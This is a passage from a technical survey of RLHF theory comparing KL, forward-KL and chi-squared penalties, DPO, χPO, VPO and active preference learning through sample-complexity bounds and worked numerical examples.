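In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that, with Bradley-Terry comparisons collected during training, the gap after $T$ rounds can be of order $1/T$ for every penalty in the table except chi-squared on its own. Their proof needs $f'$ to be undefined at zero, which rules out penalties under which the optimal policy may give a response zero probability. The bound for their optimistic algorithm contains a constant that, in the notation above, is the largest value of $w/\pi$. This constant is 1 for the KL penalty, but for forward KL it is the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which can be many orders of magnitude larger.

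Forward KL reverses the arguments of the divergence and penalises a policy for giving low probability to responses that the reference policy produces. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first $1/\varepsilon$ upper bounds for this penalty with a fixed dataset, again through pessimism. They assume observed rewards, not comparisons. Their bound has order $C_\star D^2_\star\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$, where $C_\star$ is the largest ratio of the optimal policy to the reference. It has an extra $C_\star$ compared with the KL bound, which matches the extra $u$ in the weight. For finite sets of prompts and responses, their upper bound contains $C_\star^2$ and their lower bound has no coverage factor, so the correct dependence on coverage is still unknown.

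Chi-squared behaves differently because its $f$ is strongly convex: $f''$ is at least some $\alpha>0$ everywhere. The weight is then at most $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\alpha$, so only errors under the reference policy matter, and a dataset sampled from that policy measures them directly. For such penalties, Zhao and colleagues proved in 2025 that training on the plain fitted reward needs on the order of $\log\mathcal N/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)$ samples, with no coverage assumption and no pessimism. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) finds fast rates for any strongly convex penalty in an online setting with general preferences, provided the features are diverse enough.

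The lack of a coverage assumption is less of an advantage than it looks. In the 1% example, the optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty gives the better response a probability of only 0.11. This policy is easy to learn because it stays close to the reference policy, but even a learner that found it exactly would have a suboptimality gap of 0.89.

### Back to the suboptimality gap

The earlier inequality between the two gaps also holds with any comparison policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^\star$. The loss relative to $\pi$ is at most the regularised gap plus $\beta K$, where $K=\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the second term but raises the first. If the regularised gap is $\kappa d/(\beta n)$, with other constants set to 1, the sum is smallest at

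$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa d}{Kn}},\qquad\text{where it equals}\qquad 2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa dK}{n}}.$$

With the best $\beta$, the bound on the suboptimality gap again shrinks at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. For $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$, $K=5$ and $\kappa=1$, that $\beta$ is 0.014 and the bound is 0.14, half from each term. Liu reaches the same conclusion for multi-step problems, where using the penalty only to approximate the unregularised optimum brings the sample complexity back to $1/\varepsilon^2$. No choice of $\beta$ can avoid the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, because the minimax lower bound for the suboptimality gap applies to every method, including those that train with a KL penalty.

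The fast rate does not help in this example, because at $\beta=0.014$ it would begin only at 50,000 comparisons, five times the number available. The older linear argument gives a regularised gap of $\sqrt{d/n}=0.032$, and letting $\beta$ go to zero then lowers the suboptimality bound from 0.14 to 0.032. If the data cover every policy with a factor of 1, the penalty only makes the bound worse.

Such good coverage is unlikely at a small $\beta$. A policy with a KL divergence of 5 must give some responses at least $e^5\approx 148$ times their reference probability, so coverage can be near 1 only if the features make it possible to infer the rewards of rare responses from comparisons of common ones. Otherwise $\kappa$ may be 148 even with pessimism, and the bound rises to 1.7, which is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1.

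The greedy-sampling theorem gives a much weaker guarantee after this conversion. Reducing $\beta K$ to half of a target gap $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta=\varepsilon/(2K)$, which turns the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ into $e^{4K/\varepsilon}$, or $e^{200}$ when $K=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The bound on the suboptimality gap then shrinks only like $1/\log n$, so the theorem supports the standard procedure when $\beta$ is fixed and fairly large but is of almost no use to a developer who wants the highest true reward.

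Chi-squared converts better. If the comparison policy never exceeds $\kappa$ times the reference probability, its chi-squared penalty is at most $\beta(\kappa-1)/2$. Adding this to a regularised gap of $d/(\beta n)$ and choosing the best $\beta$ gives

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{2(\kappa-1)\,d}{n}},$$

which is 0.54 for $\kappa=148$, $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$. This has the same order as the guarantee for a pessimistic policy under single-policy coverage, but it needs no confidence set, because the penalty itself keeps the policy away from responses with little data. The best $\beta$ here is 0.0037, and it depends on $\kappa$, which a developer would have to guess.

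## Guarantees for methods that train the policy directly

The methods so far fit a reward model and then train a policy on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. It starts from the closed form of the optimal regularised policy, $\pi^\star_\beta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r^\star/\beta)/Z$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r^\star(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

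$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. DPO therefore gives each candidate policy an implicit reward, $r_\pi=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and picks the policy under which the labels are most probable:

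$$\hat\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r_\pi(x_i,y_i^w)-r_\pi(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

This is the log-likelihood of an ordinary reward model with $r_\pi$ in place of $r_\theta$, so DPO is maximum likelihood over implicit rewards. If the implicit rewards of the policy class $\Pi$ are the same functions as the reward class, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO returns the policy that two-stage training would find with a perfect optimiser. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves this for unlimited data, even when neither class contains the truth. The same algebra works for a finite dataset, so the $1/n$ bounds on the regularised gap also apply to DPO when the classes match in this way.

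In DPO, $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to fit a given reward difference. If annotators prefer one response to another 73.1% of the time, the reward difference is 1. At $\beta=1$, DPO fits this by multiplying the reference policy's odds of the first response against the second by 2.72. At $\beta=0.1$, it must multiply them by about 22,000.

### Sample size, dimension and β

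Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two approaches for rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in $d_R$ features. The policies are log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is linear in $d_P$ features, up to a constant for each prompt. Leaving out $\delta$ and the small terms in $\lambda$, their bounds on the regularised gap have order

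$$\underbrace{\frac{\Lambda_R}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}}_{\text{two-stage RLHF}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\Lambda_P\,d_P}{\beta n}}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

The coverage terms $\Lambda_R$ and $\Lambda_P$ depend on the direction that the data cover least, so both bounds need all-policy coverage. The table sets these terms and $\gamma$ to 1.

| d_R | d_P | β | n | Two-stage bound | DPO bound |
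| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 |

By these formulas, two-stage training does better when comparisons are scarce, $\beta$ is small, or the reward has far fewer dimensions than the policy, and DPO does better once $n$ exceeds $d_P^2/(\beta^2d_R)$. Nika and colleagues say that two-stage training has the smaller gap when $n<d$, which they consider the usual case for language models. But the two-stage bound is vacuous in that case because it exceeds 1, the largest possible suboptimality gap.

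The suboptimality gap exceeds the KL-regularized gap by at most $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$, so adding this term to a bound on the regularized gap bounds the suboptimality gap. Two-stage training can remove the term by setting $\beta=0$, but DPO can't, because its bound grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. The best $\beta$ for DPO is of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a bound of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ if the KL divergence is moderate, compared with $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for two-stage training.

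However, the comparison at a fixed $\beta$ is misleading. When the reward and the policy use the same features, both methods return the same policy (apart from limits on the size of the weights), so neither can outperform the other. The two formulas are then the two terms of the earlier bound $\min\{\sqrt{d/n},\,d/(\beta n)\}$, and both apply to both methods. Nika and colleagues state the two-stage rate as a matching upper and lower bound, but it can't be a lower bound on the regularised gap at a fixed $\beta$, because two-stage training also reaches $1/n$ there.

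The remaining difference is in dimension. The DPO theorem requires policy features that can express every linear reward, so $d_P$ is at least $d_R$ unless some reward features are redundant. With equally good coverage, two-stage training then does at least as well at every $n$ and $\beta$. This conclusion depends on the reward being linear in its $d_R$ features.

### When one of the models is too limited

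Shi and colleagues separate the loss from a model class that can't represent the truth, which remains even with unlimited data, from the loss due to limited data. They measure both by regularised value. Their simplest example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy produces all three equally often, and the features of response 3 lie halfway between those of the other two. A log-linear policy then assigns the responses probabilities proportional to $e^a$, $e^{-a}$ and 1 for some number $a$, so it can make either response 1 or response 2 more likely than response 3, but not both.

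Suppose the reward model has no such restriction. With unlimited data it learns the true rewards, and the second stage looks for the best $a$. For $\beta<1/3$, concentrating on one good response is worth the KL penalty. DPO fits $a$ to the comparisons instead. Response 1 usually beats response 3, which favours a positive $a$, but response 2 beats it equally often, which favours a negative one. These two pairs contribute

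$$\log\sigma(\beta a)+\log\sigma(-\beta a)$$

to the expected log-likelihood, which is largest at $a=0$. The pair of responses 1 and 2 also favours $a=0$, so DPO returns the reference policy at every $\beta$. The table gives the results for $\beta=0.1$.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Regularised gap | Suboptimality gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal, without the restriction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00002 |
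| Two-stage RLHF | 0.99995 | almost 0 | 0.00005 | 0.069 | 0.00005 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

(Two-stage training could equally well choose response 2 over response 1.) The log-linear class contains a very good policy, but DPO doesn't find it because DPO selects policies by how well they predict labels, not by their value.

Restricting the reward model instead of the policy reverses the result. If the reward must be linear in the same features and the policy is unrestricted, the best-fitting reward is constant. Two-stage training then returns the reference policy, while DPO recovers the optimal one. With unlimited data, two-stage training is at least as good as DPO when only the policy class is too limited, and DPO is at least as good when only the reward class is too limited. If both classes are too limited in different ways, either method can do better.

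The first example also casts doubt on a claim in favour of DPO. Nika and colleagues consider a true reward that differs from the best linear one by up to $\epsilon$. Two-stage training then has an extra error of up to $2\epsilon$, however large $n$ is. For DPO, they replace this bound with a multiple of $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the best log-linear policy from $\pi^\star_\beta$ where that is smaller, and conclude that the extra error vanishes if $\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. In the three-response problem, this divergence stays near $\log 2$ as $\beta$ shrinks, so by their argument the extra error should vanish, but DPO's regularised gap approaches 1/3. Their conclusion depends on their assumption that the log-linear class contains $\pi^\star_\beta$, which the example violates.

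### When the reward is simpler than the policy

Language models are more likely to have a policy class that is too limited than this symmetry suggests. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it must take into account what could follow. With two tokens $a$ and $b$, the optimal probability of the first is

$$\pi^\star_\beta(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\;\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\big[\exp\big(r^\star(a,b)/\beta\big)\big].$$

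The average depends on both the reward and the reference policy, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Shi and colleagues show the statistical effect in a two-token problem where only $k$ of the $d$ reward weights for the first token are nonzero and the weights for the second token are fixed at their true values. A reward learner that searches for the best $k$ features has a mean squared error of order $k\log d/n$ on the compared pairs. The corresponding policy weights are not sparse, and no estimator of DPO's policy can do better than order $d/n$ on this problem once $n$ exceeds about $d^2$.

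The advantage is modest at realistic levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for a good reward model. With $d=4{,}096$ and 5% of the weights nonzero, $k\log d$ is about 1,700, so the squared error falls by a factor of 2.4, ignoring constants. Searching over subsets of features is also impractical for large $d$. The efficient alternative, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, has a bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. For $n$ above $d^2$, where the lower bound for DPO holds, this bound is larger than $d/n$, so the theorem doesn't show that the efficient method is better.

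A companion theorem compares the regularised gaps of the trained policies. The subset search has an upper bound of order $\sqrt{dk\log d/n}$, and DPO has a lower bound of order $d^2/n$. With the same numbers, the upper bound is below the lower bound only between about 17 million and 40 million comparisons. Beyond that range, the bounds don't show which method has the smaller gap.

The experiments used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. Two-stage training beat a version of DPO that collected new comparisons during training when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the whole policy was trainable. The first result is partly due to the experiment's design, which gave the second stage of two-stage training the true reward instead of an estimate. In a separate test with 1,000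 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. This supports the idea that rewards are easier to learn than policies, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

Larger studies that Shi and colleagues collect fit the same pattern. PPO with a good reward model beat DPO on Tulu 2 models. In the original DPO paper, DPO beat PPO, but PPO's reward model was small and briefly trained. The studies also differed in data and training methods, so reward model quality is only one possible explanation.

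These theorems do not cover a practical argument for direct training. DPO avoids PPO's optimisation error because it uses supervised learning on a fixed dataset, without sampling new responses. For log-linear policies its loss is convex, so gradient descent can find the optimum.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

DPO's penalty keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which usually also generates the responses being compared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty still doesn't do enough to keep the policy among responses that the data cover, as a guarantee under single-policy coverage would require.

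Let $e$ again be the error of the fitted reward, shifted so that it averages zero over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each prompt. A penalty acts as pessimism if it offsets whatever a policy gains from overestimated rewards. For the KL penalty, a standard inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{e/\beta}\big].$$

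The last term is the part of the gain that the penalty may fail to offset. It depends on an exponential of the error, whereas fitting the comparisons controls only the mean squared error $\nu^2=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]$. For the chi-squared penalty, measure coverage by the average probability ratio, $C_1(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, which is one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

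$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]\;\le\;\nu\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}\;\le\;\beta\,C_1(\pi)+\frac{\nu^2}{4\beta}.$$

In the earlier example, the fitted reward is 1 too high for a response that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ produces once in 10,000 samples. At $\beta=0.1$, the leftover term is about 0.12 for KL but only 0.00025 for chi-squared. The KL term is larger because the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so putting a lot of probability on a rare response adds only a small penalty.

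The chi-squared inequality leads directly to a guarantee for a policy that maximises $\hat V(\pi)-\beta C_1(\pi)$. In the three-term split, the underestimate of a comparison policy $\pi$ is at most $\nu\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}$, the middle term is at most $\beta C_1(\pi)-\beta C_1(\hat\pi)$, and the overestimate of $\hat\pi$ is at most $\beta C_1(\hat\pi)+\nu^2/(4\beta)$. The coverage of the learned policy cancels:

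$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\nu\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}+\beta\,C_1(\pi)+\frac{\nu^2}{4\beta}.$$

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

This argument uses an explicit reward model. Huang and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee for direct training with χPO, which changes one function in the DPO loss. It replaces the implicit reward $\beta\log u$, where $u=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with

$$\beta\,(u+\log u),$$

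and clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to $\pm2R$ for true rewards between 0 and $R$. The formula comes from repeating the DPO derivation with a penalty equal to the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The KL part is necessary because a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses probability zero, and then the policy no longer determines their rewards. Any positive weight on the KL part is enough.

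In the 1-in-10,000 example, the combined penalty lowers the probability of the overrated response from 0.69 to 0.0009. In general, it limits the probability ratio to about $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

Their main theorem (2024) bounds the suboptimality gap. For a finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the optimal policy under the combined penalty, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every comparison policy $\pi$,

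$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;M e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_1(\pi)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C_1(\pi)+\frac{M^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n},$$

where $M$ bounds the differences in implicit reward. Choosing the best $\beta$ makes the whole bound proportional to the first term, which is a $1/\sqrt n$ guarantee under single-policy coverage. That $\beta$ depends on $C_1(\pi)$, which developers don't know. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ without this knowledge replaces $\sqrt{C_1(\pi)}$ with $C_1(\pi)$ in the bound. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 for $R=5$, so χPO doesn't escape the exponential dependence on the reward range.

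Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which every $\beta$ makes DPO either exploit reward errors or stay too close to the reference policy, while a suitable $\beta$ works for χPO. The earlier guarantees for DPO still hold under all-policy coverage, and a KL penalty can work under single-policy coverage when combined with pessimism and an explicit reward.

As with the chi-squared penalty alone, the drawback is that rare responses get little probability even if they are better. The one in the example gets probability 0.0009 even if it is better by 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because a policy that always chose that response would have $C_1=10{,}000$.

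### One term for pessimism or optimism

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, keep the KL penalty and change how the reward is fitted. Their method, VPO, adds the best regularised value attainable under a candidate reward to the fitting problem:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\Big\{\ell(r)\pm\alpha\,\max_\pi V_{r,\beta}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood summed over the comparisons, $\alpha>0$ is a weight and $V_{r,\beta}$ is the regularised value under reward $r$. With a fixed dataset, the sign is plus, so VPO is pessimistic and favours rewards with low $V_{r,\beta}$ among those that fit almost equally well. When the learner can collect new comparisons, the sign is minus, and VPO favours rewards with high $V_{r,\beta}$. The policy then tries responses that might be good, and the next labels are used to test them.

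Adding a constant to the reward would change the promised value without changing the likelihood, so Cen and colleagues require the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. This also makes the extra term easy to compute. The maximum equals $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z(x)]$, and the DPO identity expresses $\beta\log Z(x)$ as the reward minus $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for any response, where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for $r$. Averaging over $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ removes the reward:

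$$\max_\pi V_{r,\beta}(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

VPO therefore adds one term to the DPO loss, based on the log-probability of calibration responses. The pessimistic version raises that probability, much like extra supervised fine-tuning, and the optimistic version lowers it. The pessimistic version also counters a known weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the other response's probability falls by a larger factor.

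For linear rewards and a fixed dataset, their theorem (2024) bounds the regularised gap. With $\alpha=\sqrt n$, $\lambda=1/n$, feature vectors of length at most 1 and weights of length at most $B$, the bound has order

$$\frac{e^B}{\sqrt n}\Big[\big(\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)}+\kappa\big)\,\big\|\phi_{\pi^\star_\beta}\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}+\kappa^2\Big],\qquad \kappa=\big\|\phi_{\hat\pi}-\phi_{\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

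apart from smaller terms. The first norm measures coverage of the optimal policy, but $\kappa$ depends on the learned policy, so this isn't a pure single-policy guarantee. If the learned policy's average features differ from the calibration policy's by one unit in a direction with no data, $\kappa$ is at least $\sqrt n$ and the bound grows with $n$.

The bound also shrinks more slowly than the $1/n$ rate for plain maximum likelihood with good coverage, though this may be an artifact of the analysis. The extra term shifts the fitted weights by about $1/\sqrt n$, the same order as sampling error, and the regularised gap is quadratic in such errors, so the gap itself may shrink as $1/n$.

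The argument that VPO acts pessimistically uses convexity to swap a minimum over rewards with a maximum over policies. Huang and colleagues prove that without a convexity condition, which language models don't satisfy, DPO with an added fine-tuning term does not achieve a single-policy coverage guarantee.

For the optimistic version, Cen and colleagues bound the sum of the regularised gaps over $T$ rounds. Dividing by $T$ gives an average gap of order

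$$e^{2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_{\mathrm{cal}}\,d}{T}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\kappa_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the largest ratio of $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 160,000.

Small simulations suggest that VPO performs much better than these bounds imply. With a fixed dataset, the pessimistic version had a smaller gap than plain maximum likelihood at every sample size, averaged over 50 runs. The optimistic version did slightly worse for the first 100 rounds and better in the long run. The simulations used 10 or 50 responses and $\beta$ of 1 or 5, so they provide little evidence about performance at small $\beta$, where the bound is weakest.

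## Guarantees when comparisons are collected during training

The optimistic version of VPO differs from most of the earlier methods because it influences which responses the annotators compare next. Theorems about fixed datasets have to assume that the data cover the best policy. A learner that collects comparisons during training can identify directions its data don't cover and select comparisons that provide information about them. Its guarantees can therefore omit the coverage assumption, but they have to account for the comparisons used for exploration.

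### From regret to the gap of one policy

Theorems in this setting usually bound the regret, which adds up the suboptimality gaps of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ that the learner goes through:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\big[V(\pi^\star)-V(\pi_t)\big].$$

The simplest way to get a single final policy is to draw $t$ uniformly at random from $1, \dots, T$ for each prompt and answer with $\pi_t$. The value of this mixture is the average of the values $V(\pi_t)$, so its gap is exactly $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. A regret of 300 after 10,000 rounds gives a gap of 0.03, and a regret bound of $c\sqrt T$ gives a gap bound of $c/\sqrt T$. The regularised gap is at most the regularised regret divided by $T$, because the KL penalty is convex and so the mixture's penalty is at most the average penalty.

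Serving thousands of language models at once is impractical. Drawing one of these policies at random and keeping it gives the same average gap as serving them all, and the drawn policy has at most twice that gap with probability at least one half. At least one policy does no worse than the average, but finding it takes additional comparisons on a validation set.

### The cost of exploration

Write $u_t$ for the feature difference in comparison $t$, with length at most 1, and let $A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}u_su_s^\top$. The learner's uncertainty about a new comparison is $\|u_t\|_{A_t^{-1}}$, which is large when earlier comparisons say little about that direction. Pick any threshold $c$ and let $a=\log(1+c^2)$. However long the learner continues, the number of comparisons with an uncertainty above $c$ is at most

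$$\frac{3d}{a}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{a\lambda}\right).$$

Each comparison whose uncertainty exceeds $c$ multiplies the determinant of $A_t$ by more than $1+c^2$. The determinant can grow only polynomially because the $u_t$ have bounded length, so the number of such comparisons is limited. With $d=10$ and $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty exceeds 1 at most 38 times and 0.1 at most about 13,900 times.

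If a learner always queries the comparison it is most uncertain about, its uncertainty eventually becomes small for all comparisons. The time this takes depends on $d$ rather than on the quality of an existing dataset.

### Iterative preference learning

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, build an algorithm on this fact for linear rewards and a KL penalty. It uses two policies. In each round it takes these steps:

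1. Fit $\hat\theta_t$ by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far.
2. Compute the main policy $\pi_t$, the optimal regularised policy for the fitted reward. It has no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.
3. Choose a second policy that differs from $\pi_t$ where the uncertainty is high. For a candidate $\pi$, the uncertainty is
$$U_t(\pi)=b_t\,\mathbb E_x\big\|\phi(x,\pi)-\phi(x,\pi_t)\big\|_{A_t^{-1}},$$
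where $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of $\pi$'s responses to $x$ and $b_t$ is the confidence radius. The second policy maximises $U_t(\pi)$ among policies with $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)]\le U_t(\pi)$.
4. For each prompt in a batch of $m$, draw one response from each policy, ask an annotator which is better, and add the label to the data.

At the end, a validation set decides which of the main policies to return.

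The constraint in step 3 looks arbitrary, but it follows from an exact expression for the regularised gap of the main policy:

$$V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\pi_t)=\mathbb E_x\big[(\theta^\star-\hat\theta_t)^\top(\phi(x,\pi^\star_\beta)-\phi(x,\pi_t))\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\,\|\,\pi_t)\big].$$

When $\theta^\star$ lies within the confidence radius, the first term on the right is at most $U_t(\pi^\star_\beta)$. The left side is never negative, so the KL term is also at most $U_t(\pi^\star_\beta)$, and the optimal policy satisfies the constraint. The second policy has the largest uncertainty of all policies that satisfy the constraint. The gap of the main policy is therefore at most the uncertainty of the comparisons annotators are about to make, and that uncertainty cannot stay high for long.

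With batches of $m=d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ and about $d\log d$ rounds, some round's main policy has a regularised gap of order $\varepsilon$ with high probability. The total number of comparisons is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The pessimistic MLE needs on the order of $d\Lambda^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons to reach the same suboptimality gap, where $\Lambda$ is its coverage term. Exploration replaces $\Lambda^2$ with $d$, which improves the bound if the existing data barely cover the best policy but worsens it if they cover that policy well, with $\Lambda$ near 1. Later methods for the regularised gap, such as two-stage and greedy sampling, also improve the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$.

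For $d=10$, rewards that differ by at most 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons, with constants set to 1. For $d=4{,}096$ it gives about 43,800 rounds, which would take some 840 years at the weekly pace that Xiong and colleagues describe as typical of industry. (They define the number of rounds as the smallest $T$ with $T\ge d\log T$. Taken literally that is 1, so they must mean the larger solution.)

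Step 3 is also hard to carry out with neural networks, which have no closed-form uncertainty. Developers instead use substitutes for the second policy, none of which has the theorem's guarantee. Anthropic paired models from different training steps, and the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is best-of-N sampling from the main policy, which keeps the KL divergence from the main policy to at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 1.2 for $N=8$.

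Xiong and colleagues prove that the second policy can be $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ if an existing dataset already covers the difference between the optimal and reference policies. New comparisons should still help, because the main policy moves towards the optimum and its responses become more relevant. The condition requires the old dataset to be about as large as the new one. They note that Llama 2's datasets were similar in size, with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.

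### Choosing which prompts to label

Developers can also decide which prompts to send to annotators. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, propose an algorithm, APO, that searches over all prompts and pairs of responses and asks about the triple with the highest uncertainty:

$$(x_t,y_t,y'_t)=\arg\max_{x,y,y'}\big\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y')\big\|_{H_t^{-1}},\qquad H_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\sigma'(\hat\theta_t^\top u_s)\,u_su_s^\top .$$

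The weight $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the fitted reward difference, so it is small for past comparisons with a predictable winner. After $n$ queries, APO averages its parameter estimates and returns the greedy policy for that average.

In the four-response problem where the plain MLE fails, 99 of 100 comparisons might be between responses 1 and 2, and one between responses 2 and 3. If we ignore the slope weights and $\lambda$, the uncertainty is 0.10 for the first pair and 1 for the second. APO would next compare response 1 with 3 or response 2 with 4, since both pairs involve the first weight, which only one earlier comparison involved. A hundred such queries reduce the uncertainty about that weight from 1 to 0.1.

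Das and colleagues bound the suboptimality gap on the worst prompt, which is at least as large as the average gap $V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)$. If $B$ bounds the length of $\theta^\star$, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{B^{3/2}\,d}{\sqrt{\gamma\,n}}$$

up to logarithms. The curvature constant appears under the square root, whereas the pessimistic MLE's bound contains $1/\gamma$. For a reward range of 5, this reduces the factor from about 150 to 12.

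They also prove that a learner who picks prompts uniformly at random can have a constant gap. Their example has $N$ prompts with two responses each, and one prompt's feature difference points in a different direction from all the others. With a million prompts and 10,000 comparisons, there is a 98% chance that the annotators never see the odd prompt and the better response wins every comparison. The MLE then picks the wrong response to the odd prompt and loses 13.8 units of reward there.

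This result depends heavily on the worst-prompt measure. Averaged over the million prompts, the loss is 0.000014. The example supports choosing prompts actively if rare prompts matter, as they might for safety, but it isn't evidence that uniform sampling gives a large average gap.

In the experiments, APO chose response pairs from a fixed pool instead of generating new ones. On film reviews with GPT-2, a reward model trained on 5% of the pool, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% chosen by APO beat one trained with the random 40% in 60% of cases. A test on Anthropic's dialogue data gave the same win rate, but Das and colleagues had built that pool to contain many hard pairs and few easy ones, which favours careful selection.

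### Is the exponential factor unavoidable?

Theorists have removed the leading dependence on $\gamma$ from bounds for logistic bandits, a related problem that measures the learner's loss in win probability. Das and colleagues believe that the factor $1/\sqrt\gamma$ has to remain in RLHF because RLHF measures loss in reward. The earlier lower-bound problem with raised rewards supports this view, since annotators there compare each of two good responses only with a much worse one, and the unavoidable loss grows like $1/\sqrt\gamma$.

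But a learner that chooses its own comparisons can compare two similarly good responses directly, instead of comparing each with a third whose reward is far from theirs. If the two rewards differ by a small $\varepsilon$, the better response wins with probability about $0.5+\varepsilon/4$, so on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are enough to identify it, however high both rewards are. A tournament that compares each response with the current best, and replaces the current best only after a clear win, finds a response within $\varepsilon$ of the best without any exponential factor in the number of comparisons. That number still grows with the number of prompts and responses, which the linear model is meant to avoid.

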